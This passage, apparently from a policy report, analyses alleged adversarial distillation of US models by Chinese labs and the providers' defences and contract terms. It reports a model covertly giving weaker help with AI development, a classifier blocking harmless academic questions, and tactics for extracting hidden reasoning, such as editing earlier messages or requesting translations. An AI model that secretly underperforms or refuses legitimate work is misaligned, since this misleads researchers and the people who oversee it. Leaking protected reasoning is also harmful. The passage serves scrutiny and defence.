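None of these models could have contributed to the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the whole series. In that case, "mid-2025" is too early an end date, because nobody outside Anthropic's circle of testers could have queried Sonnet 4.5 before late September. Perhaps the agencies combined evidence from several periods under one heading. Even with this mistake, DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o in 2024. But most of the list is irrelevant to the usual question of whether R1 owed its abilities to American models.

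The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which fits badly in a warning about extracting restricted capabilities because OpenAI released it as an open-weight model under a permissive licence.

The published facts also do not establish that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much the outputs added to a trained model.

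### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic published a much longer report two days after the advisory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven laboratories and gives volumes for five of them, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days:

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
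| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals make a poor ranking because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two would double-count some of the activity.

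If Alibaba had made at most 28.8 million exchanges by 5 June, it must have made at least 122 million in the following eight weeks, or nearly 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of almost 3 million a day. Most of the campaign would then have taken place after Anthropic had identified it and written to the Senate. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, in which case the June figure was far too low.

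Alibaba's operators mostly had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and converted the results into training data. Anthropic says Alibaba used the data to help train three versions of its Qwen models and used Claude to help build its systems for developing models.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers got Claude's answers and believed they came from Kimi or a DeepSeek model. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models but later replayed their conversations through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to collect such conversations.

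These customers had not agreed to send their data to an American company. According to Anthropic, the relayed material included surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, working passwords for a Russian government database and plans for a Chinese company's main AI programme. Anthropic can clearly learn a lot from the contents of its traffic, which may be one reason it is confident about who was behind it.

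Anthropic gives no volumes for SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that the purpose was to collect users' exchanges.

### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI's post of 30 September describes a smaller operation with a narrower aim. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, summarises the timeline. OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it observed 4,000 users sending 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

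The operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. They manipulated the model into reproducing the hidden text in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Anthropic describes Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar tactic against Claude.

OpenAI calls the activity consistent with adversarial distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone trained a model on the results. It was unsure whether all the activity was connected, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this attribution. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

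### Telling extraction from heavy use

Anthropic lists three hallmarks of distillation: a very large volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is most useful for training. The agencies add some signs that a company can read from its billing records. Most of these have innocent explanations:

| Sign | Why a copier would produce it | Who else produces it |
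|---|---|---|
| Very high volume | Training takes many examples | A business that answers its customers with the model |
| One template used thousands of times | The student needs data in a uniform format | A benchmark, which puts the same instructions around every question |
| Focus on one valuable skill | The student is weak at it | A researcher measuring that skill |
| Requests for complete reasoning | Full traces teach more than answers | A researcher checking whether the reasoning is sound |
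| A new account that immediately uses its full allowance | It replaces a banned account | A tester starting an evaluation |
| A switch to a new model within a day | The copier wants the best teacher | Anyone who compares models on release |
| Many accounts with shared payments and timing | The copier is hiding the scale of its work | Customers of a reseller |

The last row is the most informative, because an honest tester rarely needs thousands of accounts under false names. Using so many accounts also makes the campaigns hard to detect from any single account. In the June figures, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day. The accounts that carried Moonshot's relayed requests averaged about six a day, and the users in OpenAI's July campaign sent four prompts each in two days. A programmer working with an AI agent can easily exceed these daily rates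 in an hour, because the agent sends a new request after each step. The average reached a conspicuous level only at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, when over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or around 850 each.

A provider therefore has to link accounts before it can recognise a campaign, and in doing so it can wrongly include people who have no part in it. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers also use resellers, so a safety researcher's repetitive benchmark questions could go through the same accounts as a distiller's requests. Elsewhere in its September report, Anthropic describes an account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so dividing the pool's traffic among the companies must have taken some judgement.

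Google's example shows the same overlap on a smaller scale. Someone who writes in Korean might reasonably ask the model to think in Korean too. The instruction was suspicious because it appeared in over 100,000 prompts on a wide range of tasks.

Analysing requests can also miss distillation altogether. The conversations that SenseTime bought looked like ordinary use because the people who wrote the prompts had real questions, and somebody sold the transcripts afterwards.

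### What outsiders can check

The volumes, the number of accounts and the links to particular companies all come from the accusers. Outsiders can't inspect the IP addresses, the payment records or the metadata that supposedly matched Moonshot's senior staff. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by a Washington think tank that sees distillation as a serious threat, warns that the figures are providers' allegations, not independently verified counts. It adds that using a proxy service doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

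OpenAI, Anthropic and the agencies all name DeepSeek and Moonshot. This agreement supports the accusations less than it seems to, because some of the later ones may rest on the same evidence as the earlier ones. Anthropic gives technical indicators to other AI companies and to the authorities, and OpenAI shared information about its case with the Frontier Model Forum.

According to Johnson, independent researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which confirms that the hidden reasoning could be extracted. The Stack reports on a paper about the same kind of weakness and about signs that some open-weight models might have benefited from it. Joachim Schaeffer, who co-wrote the paper, stressed that the observations were not proof. A model's reasoning may closely resemble Claude's because the model learned from text on the web or from data that its developer was allowed to use.

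Outsiders could also have tested the claim about relayed requests, at least while the relaying was happening. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so a suspicious customer could have compared the service's replies with those of a copy running elsewhere. Parikh's one-word questions might have identified Claude. Catching DeepSeek would have been harder. Anthropic says DeepSeek chose which requests to relay by checking whether they came from certain coding tools, so a tester who sent questions to its API in the usual way would have received DeepSeek's own answers.

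Some of Anthropic's strongest evidence concerns what users did rather than how much they used Claude. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu's employees switched to other models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker. If these descriptions are accurate, there is little doubt about what the users were doing. But the descriptions depend on Anthropic's reading of conversations that nobody else can see, so a confidential review of the logs by an outside auditor would do more to settle the matter than more figures on volume.

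### Whether volume shows an effect

Exchange counts are a poor measure of what a company gained, partly because they combine different activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot relayed requests from its customers, who got answers whether or not the company later trained on those exchanges. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges and yield one training example.

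Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but it doesn't show how much Qwen or Kimi improved.

Benchmark scores over time can't settle it either. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates that the American lead was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 by November 2025. More recently, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

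Much of the narrowing therefore came before the period the published counts cover. The gap then widened during 2025, when, according to the agencies, DeepSeek and Moonshot were already distilling American models. Chinese laboratories might have fallen even further behind without distillation, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP itself says that convergence doesn't establish causation and that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains.

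An article in Just Security, a law and policy publication, says more confidently that the February disclosures made clear that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. That may be true, but the disclosures offer little support for it in DeepSeek's case. Anthropic's February post gives no dates for the 150,000 exchanges it reported, so nobody can connect them to the model that made DeepSeek famous.

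### The replies from China

The accused companies have said very little in public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The closest thing to a detailed defence is still DeepSeek's statement in the R1 paper about V3's pretraining data. That statement responded to older accusations and doesn't address fake accounts or relayed requests.

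The Chinese government has said more. Its Ministry of Commerce first responded in July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the ministry's statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. According to CSET's introduction, the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

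The Chinese government repeated both arguments the day after the advisory. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report a fuller statement from the Commerce Ministry. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said that calling it an attack was a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence for its accusations.

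The complaint about evidence is largely fair. The advisory's attribution section lists models and skills but doesn't explain how the agencies know who distilled them. The double-standard argument is also partly fair, since American developers do train on the outputs of Chinese models. But DeepSeek lets anyone do that with R1, whereas Anthropic forbids it and doesn't sell Claude in China. Saying that distillation is common also doesn't answer the most serious allegations, because using false identities and stolen payment cards and secretly forwarding customers' data are not standard practice in AI research.

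### Disclosure and the argument over chips

Critics also question why the companies published when they did. Ground News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Labs Used 24,000 Fake Accounts to Copy Claude* notes that Anthropic's February post came a month after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia and other American suppliers export chips to China. Anthropic opposed looser export controls and devoted a section of its post to the subject. OpenAI's memo had an equally political purpose. Its title, as Mahmood cites it, referred to "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Within a day, FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, presented the memo as evidence that China uses distillation to get around chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry instead accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing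 power.

Anthropic openly links its findings to export controls, which it says it has consistently supported. It says the public needs to know about distillation to judge the controls properly, because otherwise people see Chinese laboratories advancing quickly and conclude that the controls have failed. Anthropic argues that these advances depend in significant part on American models, and that extracting capabilities on this scale itself takes advanced chips. It says it published its findings to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome.

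A company with a political motive can still report its logs accurately, so the motive justifies asking for more evidence but not dismissing the evidence already given. The weak point in Anthropic's argument is the claim that Chinese advances depend significantly on extraction. A count of exchanges can't establish that claim, and the case for tighter chip controls rests partly on it.

Anthropic benefits if the government restrains its competitors, but its allegation against Alibaba might well make investors wonder how long its lead can last if a rival can reduce it with fake accounts and harmless-looking questions. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune as Anthropic moved towards selling shares to the public, describes the company as alleging that Alibaba found a cheaper way to close an already narrowing gap. Osmonbekov also notes that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation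 at scale, which left Anthropic to rely on its own defences while it asked the government for help.

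## Anthropic's 2026 defences and their cost to legitimate users

In February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on keeping distillers out. It described classifiers that searched its API traffic for distillation, and tools that linked accounts acting together. It also described stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most often to set up accounts. Anthropic was still developing measures to make its models' outputs less useful for training.

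许 reports that by October Anthropic had put much of its effort into protecting the reasoning trace, which it considers the part distillers want most. In Anthropic's own experiment, a student model learned more from full traces than from summaries, which supports that view.

### Locking the reasoning to a conversation

The API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer can't read but has to send back. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a program conversing with Claude sends the whole history every time: the system prompt, the list of tools Claude may use, the earlier messages and the thinking blocks. Claude can then continue from its earlier reasoning.

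Even with thinking blocks encrypted, a user could get Claude to print its reasoning in readable form by editing the conversation before a block, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*. To prevent this, Anthropic introduced a measure of the same name. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. Developers can choose to have the API remove the affected blocks instead, but Claude then answers without that part of its reasoning.

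Suppose a program asks Claude to plan a trip for two people, receives an answer that includes a thinking block, and then changes "two" to "three" in the original message before asking about hotels. The API rejects the request because the thinking block was produced in a conversation about two people. The program can avoid the error by leaving the first message unchanged and mentioning the third traveller in a new one.

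At first the check applied only to accounts opened from 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that two newer models enforce it for every account:

| Model | Accounts opened from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Covered | Not covered |

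Anthropic also restricts which models and accounts can use a block. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers. Such restrictions stop a distiller from taking a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model with weaker safeguards. Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so a distiller gets less use out of old transcripts after Anthropic bans the account that collected them. The account rule also protects privacy, since a leaked transcript may contain personal information hidden in the encrypted text.

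Honest developers have to adapt too. Many programs rewrite earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as to replace a long conversation with a summary, insert reminders or change the available tools. Anthropic offers other ways to do this in the common cases. Developers can also let the API drop the thinking blocks, but Claude may then produce many more output tokens, which the customer pays for. A developer who deletes a password or personal data from the history must also delete every thinking block after the point where that information first appeared. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

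Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told OpenAI and Anthropic about a weakness in the protection of hidden reasoning, as weijinresearch recounts.

### Classifiers, charges and bans

The second layer is a two-stage classifier that screens for attempts to extract reasoning. Filters of this type usually run a quick check on every request and a slower, more accurate one on whatever the first check flags. If the first stage flagged 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirmed 2% of those, the filter would block 0.1% of honest requests. The catch rates also multiply, so if each stage caught 95% of the extraction attempts it received, the two together would catch about 90%.

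Anthropic says its classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%. According to 许, the classifier has stopped several new tactics, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. The classifier runs on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when one of the company's safety classifiers declines a request, the customer receives a refusal that names the policy area and can usually get an answer by sending the request to another Claude model. An earlier version of the document lists one category for requests that ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning and another for work that could help to develop competing models. It warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the second category.

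The third layer deters repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also again charged for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%. In the earlier version of *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic had promised not to bill for refusals that arrived before any output.

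If every request costs the same amount c and a share s of the attempts succeed, then:

cost of each success when blocked requests are free = c

cost of each success when blocked requests are charged = c / s

A distiller who succeeds once in ten attempts therefore pays ten times as much per success under the new rule. The average honest customer pays for fewer than one wrongly blocked request per thousand sent. The charge is small but hard to justify to a customer who was blocked by mistake.

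Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation by October, some within two hours of starting an attack. It said publicly that turning away distillers had cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. The company has a fair point that providers have a financial incentive not to block distillers, since distillers are paying customers and defences cost money. It also wants other providers to adopt similar measures, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

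### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic wrote in October that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, quotes a narrower description of the same result, that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

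The figure therefore measures how much reasoning distillers obtained, not how much worse their models became, and a distiller can still train on Claude's ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If a distiller found a method that its systems missed, the measured amount would fall while the real amount stayed the same. A buyer of other people's transcripts, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime was, might not appear in the count.

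Even a 99% reduction in extraction can leave enough data for training. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report produced about 190 million exchanges. If that number fell by 90% to 99%, 1.9 million to 19 million exchanges of similar value would remain, while DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train the models it distilled from R1. The comparison is rough, because many of the 190 million exchanges never yielded a full trace, but it suggests that a reduction at the lower end of the claimed range would hinder a well-organised distiller and might not stop it.

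### How many blocks are mistakes

A false positive rate below 0.1% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how rare extraction attempts are. Take a hypothetical million requests that include 100 extraction attempts, and a filter that catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else:

| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 100 | 90 |
| Other requests | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

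Only about 8% of the blocked requests are extraction attempts. If the million requests included 10,000 attempts instead, the same filter would correctly block 9,000 requests and wrongly block 990. It would make equal numbers of correct and wrong blocks if there were one attempt for every 900 other requests.

Anthropic has published an upper limit for the filter's false positive rate, but not its catch rate, the total number of requests or the share that are extraction attempts. According to its September report, distillers sent almost 3 million requests a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign. If all of them were extraction attempts and the filter had the rates above, it would have blocked more extraction attempts than legitimate requests unless Anthropic's other customers sent more than about 2.7 billion requests a day. If attempts then fell by 99%, that threshold would drop to about 27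 million. As distillers give up, a larger share of blocks falls on legitimate users, even if the filter gets no less accurate.

A low false positive rate per request also adds up for heavy users. If mistakes were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. In practice, mistakes probably affect mostly people whose work resembles extraction. Suppose 100 of the million requests come from researchers who study how models reason, and the filter blocks half of those requests. Those 50 mistakes raise the overall false positive rate by only 0.005 percentage points. A filter can therefore meet the 0.1% standard and still make one line of research almost impossible.

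The site seconds0 reports that another Anthropic filter, Fable 5's safety classifier, blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, or 36%. The test covered one configuration at one point in time, the questions weren't a sample of normal traffic, and nothing shows that the distillation filter was involved. Anthropic has reasons to be cautious, since Fable without its safeguards can hack as well as the company's more restricted model, Mythos. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic says it is working to reduce such mistakes.

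### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has built similar protection. Its API ties hidden reasoning to the messages before it, and if a user edits one of those messages, the API drops the reasoning that follows. Anthropic's API returns an error by default, which interrupts the program but is harder to overlook. OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools, in case they contain reasoning, as O'Shei describes.

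OpenAI measures success by testing attacks on its own models, and the share that extracted reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A machine-written news summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), also reports that extraction from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

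These figures measure how well each model resists known attack methods, while Anthropic's count reflects what distillers actually took, as far as the company could see. In July's campaign against OpenAI, users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts in two days. At the test's success rates, that many attempts would have succeeded 8,640 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer one. Determined attackers can send millions of prompts, so bans and usage limits still matter.

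Google's February report described two measures for Gemini, summarised reasoning and systems that catch attacks as they happen.

### Spoiling the answers as training data

Providers can also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, as the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which makes a model favour words that read normally but would damage a student model trained on them.

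The model's owner can't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It first calculates how the stand-in's weights would have to change for its test results to get worse, and makes a second copy with its weights moved slightly in that direction. For each possible next token, it then compares the two copies:

harm = (ln p(token, damaged copy) − ln p(token, original copy)) / ε

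Here p is the probability that each copy gives the token, and ε is the size of the change. If damaging the model makes a token more likely, then training on that token also pushes the model towards the damage, at least for small steps. The owner adds the harm to the teacher's usual score for the token:

score = ln p(token, teacher) / T + λ × harm

T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. The model converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way and picks a token. An invented example, with T = 1, shows the trade-off. The teacher is partway through a mathematical argument and is about to choose a connecting word:

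| Next word | Teacher's probability | Harm | Probability with λ = 1 | Probability with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | 0 | 31% | 2% |
| hence | 35% | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| but | 5% | 2 | 19% | 73% |

With λ = 1, the teacher most often writes "hence", which a reader would hardly notice. With λ = 3, it usually writes "but", which may make the argument wrong.

Savani and colleagues found the same trade-off. Stronger settings protected the traces better but also lowered the teacher's accuracy. At similar teacher accuracy, students learned much less mathematics from the altered traces than from ordinary ones. The method still worked when the student came from a different model family than the stand-in model.

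Simpler alterations have had less effect. In a comparison of nine defences, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights learned from one with 14 billion. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely hurt the student, and poisoned data mostly made its conversation less fluent. Removing the reasoning altogether cut the student's score in mathematics from 67.8% to 31.4% but didn't affect its programming. These figures may overstate the protection, because the copier didn't try to get around the defences, for example with the further reinforcement learning that Javaheri and colleagues tried.

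### When the provider doesn't tell the user

An outside evaluator can easily look like a distiller. A university group, for example, might open a new account and send 2,000 medical questions in one template, asking for complete reasoning each time. The group can ask for access if the provider refuses, but if the provider secretly alters the answers, the group unknowingly tests a product that ordinary customers never receive.

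Suppose the real model makes mistakes on 4% of the questions and the alterations spoil another 3%. The group will report 140 errors instead of 80, so the provider's own alterations will make its model look worse in print than it is. Alterations could also hide a real fault, for example by removing a detail that would have revealed it. Other researchers might then fail to reproduce the result and blame the first group.

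The group could protect itself by sending the same questions from a second account and comparing the two sets of answers. Gao and colleagues' test for whether two services run the same model would suit this comparison. However, identical prompts from linked accounts are also a sign of distillation.

Secrecy has a practical advantage. A copier that sees a refusal knows to try something else, but one that receives secretly altered answers may waste money on bad data. In June 2026, Anthropic used a related argument for a restriction with a different purpose. It disclosed in Fable 5's documentation that the model would, without telling the user, give less effective help with developing frontier language models. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to an extract in *If Claude Fable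 stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). According to the same extract, Fable's interventions against distillation were visible.

AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the decision within days. Users would now see when a flagged request was sent to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. The company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and reach customers sooner. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", as quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It kept the restriction itself, partly on national security grounds, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

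The reasons for that reversal apply at least as strongly to altered answers. A researcher can work around a refusal but can't correct for a change nobody has disclosed. If the filter in the hypothetical example altered answers instead of blocking requests, it would alter the answers to about 1,000 honest requests for every 90 extraction attempts. Secretly altering answers is easier to justify when the target is a network of thousands of accounts under false names than when it is one account sending repetitive prompts. The advisory's recommendation would be much safer if it required evidence of that kind of network.

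### What hidden reasoning costs outside scrutiny

Anthropic's API can return a thinking block with an empty text field, so customers can't read the reasoning, but Anthropic charges them the same as if the text were visible. O'Shei argues that users need to see the reasoning. When a model works alone on a long task, its reasoning is often the first sign that something is going wrong, and an operator who can see it may be able to stop the model before it deletes files or sends a message.

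A summary of the model's reasoning meets part of this need. It may show that an agent has begun the wrong task, but an outsider can't check what the summary omits, which could be the most important part for safety research. For example, a model might write that it suspects it is being tested, or that it has found a way to cheat, and a one-line summary might mention only that it considered several approaches. Only the provider can read the original, so an outside evaluator has to trust the company whose model is being evaluated. Full traces have limits too, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

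Preserved thinking restricts some experiments as well. A researcher may want to change one fact early in a conversation, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the model reaches a different conclusion. With Fable 5.2, the API either rejects the edited conversation or removes the later reasoning, so the two versions differ in their reasoning as well as in the changed fact. The researcher can still run both versions from the beginning, but can no longer test how the model responds to a change while holding its earlier reasoning constant. Sharing work is also harder, because when a second laboratory replays a transcript with the newest models, Claude answers without the original reasoning unless the laboratories have linked accounts, and the API returns no error.

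The stricter verification introduced in February affects researchers before they send any prompts. Universities and security research programmes are among the main places where outside testers work, so the checks affect many of the people best able to find faults. An established laboratory can presumably prove its identity easily, but a student or an independent researcher may find it harder. The provider also learns who is testing its model, though a good audit may depend on the provider treating the tester like any other customer.

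Providers still have substantial reasons to hide reasoning. Full traces help a copier more than summaries do, at least initially, including in security work, where attackers can use the same skills. Traces can also contain private information. These reasons justify withholding traces from anonymous accounts that send millions of requests, but they are weaker when an identified auditor needs a few thousand traces, far fewer than the campaigns collected. A provider could give such auditors the full text under a confidentiality agreement, and a safe harbour could protect those the provider turns away.

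## Contract terms that forbid training on a model's outputs

Providers back up their technical defences with contracts. Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms of service, and most large providers forbid customers in these terms from training competing models on their models' outputs. American courts may well refuse to enforce such a ban, but a provider can close an account without going to court.

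### What the clauses cover

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals who use ChatGPT, and a separate services agreement applies to businesses and API users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, in force since June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, apply to its API customers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley, quotes the equivalent clause for Google's Gemini API.

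| Terms | Date | Models customers may not train | Other bans | Owner of the outputs | Exception in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 1 January 2026 | "models that compete with OpenAI" | Reverse engineering; automated extraction of outputs | The user | None |
| OpenAI, businesses and API | May 2025 | Models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Reverse engineering, including "model extraction"; unapproved extraction of data | The customer | Classifiers that the customer keeps private; models customised through OpenAI's own services |
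| Anthropic, commercial | 17 June 2025 | "competing AI models" | Reverse engineering; duplicating the service; helping others to do so | The customer | Uses that Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google, Gemini API | 5 February 2025 | "models that compete with the Services" | Reverse engineering; extracting or replicating any component | Google makes no claim | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | No restriction | None | DeepSeek makes no claim | Not needed |

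None of these clauses has an exception for research or evaluation. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version of OpenAI's services agreement, effective from 1 January 2026, so a customer relying on the exception for classifiers would need to check that it is still there. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same bans as the American version. In both, the ban on reverse engineering does not apply where the law prohibits such a ban.

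Elon Musk's xAI has a similar rule. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, Legal Layer's July 2026 guide for software developers, lists SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) and the French company Mistral among the providers that forbid customers to build competing models from outputs. Microsoft's 2024 terms for Copilot went further and ruled out using the service's data to "create, train or improve" any other AI service, competing or not.

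Meta, by contrast, has loosened its terms. Its licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta lifted the ban but required developers who train a model on Llama's outputs to begin that model's name with "Llama".

### Three users

Nothing in the table prohibits an academic from sending 5,000 exam questions through OpenAI's API and publishing the error rate. Using a script to collect the answers from an ordinary ChatGPT account would breach the ban on automated extraction, even though the published result would be the same.

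Research that probes a model more deeply is riskier. OpenAI's services agreement counts "model extraction or stealing attacks" as reverse engineering, so a team that measured a model's hidden width, as Carlini and colleagues did, would need OpenAI's permission. The agreement also bans bypassing safety measures, which testers do whenever they check whether a jailbreak works. An auditor who trained a surrogate model could be accused of model extraction even if nobody else used the copy. According to Henderson and Lemley, AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, claiming that the researchers were distilling the companies' models.

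The second user is a shop that has GPT label 50,000 customer emails as complaints or praise, then trains a small classifier to do the sorting. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement permits this for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the shop doesn't distribute or sell the classifier. If the shop publishes it, the exception no longer applies, and whether the training is allowed depends on whether an email sorter competes with OpenAI.

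The agreement does not define "compete". A broad reading would cover almost any useful model, since GPT can sort emails too, while a narrow one would cover only general-purpose assistants. Anthropic's and Google's clauses are just as vague and don't mention classifiers. Under Microsoft's 2024 wording, the shop would probably be in breach either way.

The third user trains a general chatbot on 800,000 answers and releases its weights. This would very likely breach OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms, because people could use the new model instead of paying for the original. The clauses don't exempt non-commercial work, so they would apply even if the developer was a university or gave the model away. The same project would be permitted with R1 as the teacher. It would also be permitted with Llama 3.1, as long as the new model's name met the license's requirements.

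### Who owns the answers

Henderson and Lemley doubt that an American court would enforce the bans, and their argument starts with who owns the outputs. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work, including people who never signed a contract. But American law grants copyright only to human authors. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare doesn't choose the rhymes or the words, so the Office does not regard the poem as a human's work.

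The company that built the model had even less to do with that poem. If anyone has a claim, it is more likely the user, who may have written an unusually creative prompt or heavily reworked the answer.

The providers' contracts also weaken any copyright claim. OpenAI transfers all its rights in the output, "if any", to the user, so it would have little basis for suing that user for copying the text. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms made the transfer conditional on the user obeying the rest of the contract, but that condition would help Anthropic only if there were a copyright to transfer.

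### When copyright law overrides the contract

Without a copyright in the outputs, a provider has to rely on the contract. State law governs contracts in the United States, but the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can also apply to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts. Otherwise a company could use a contract to reclaim what Congress deliberately left free for everyone.

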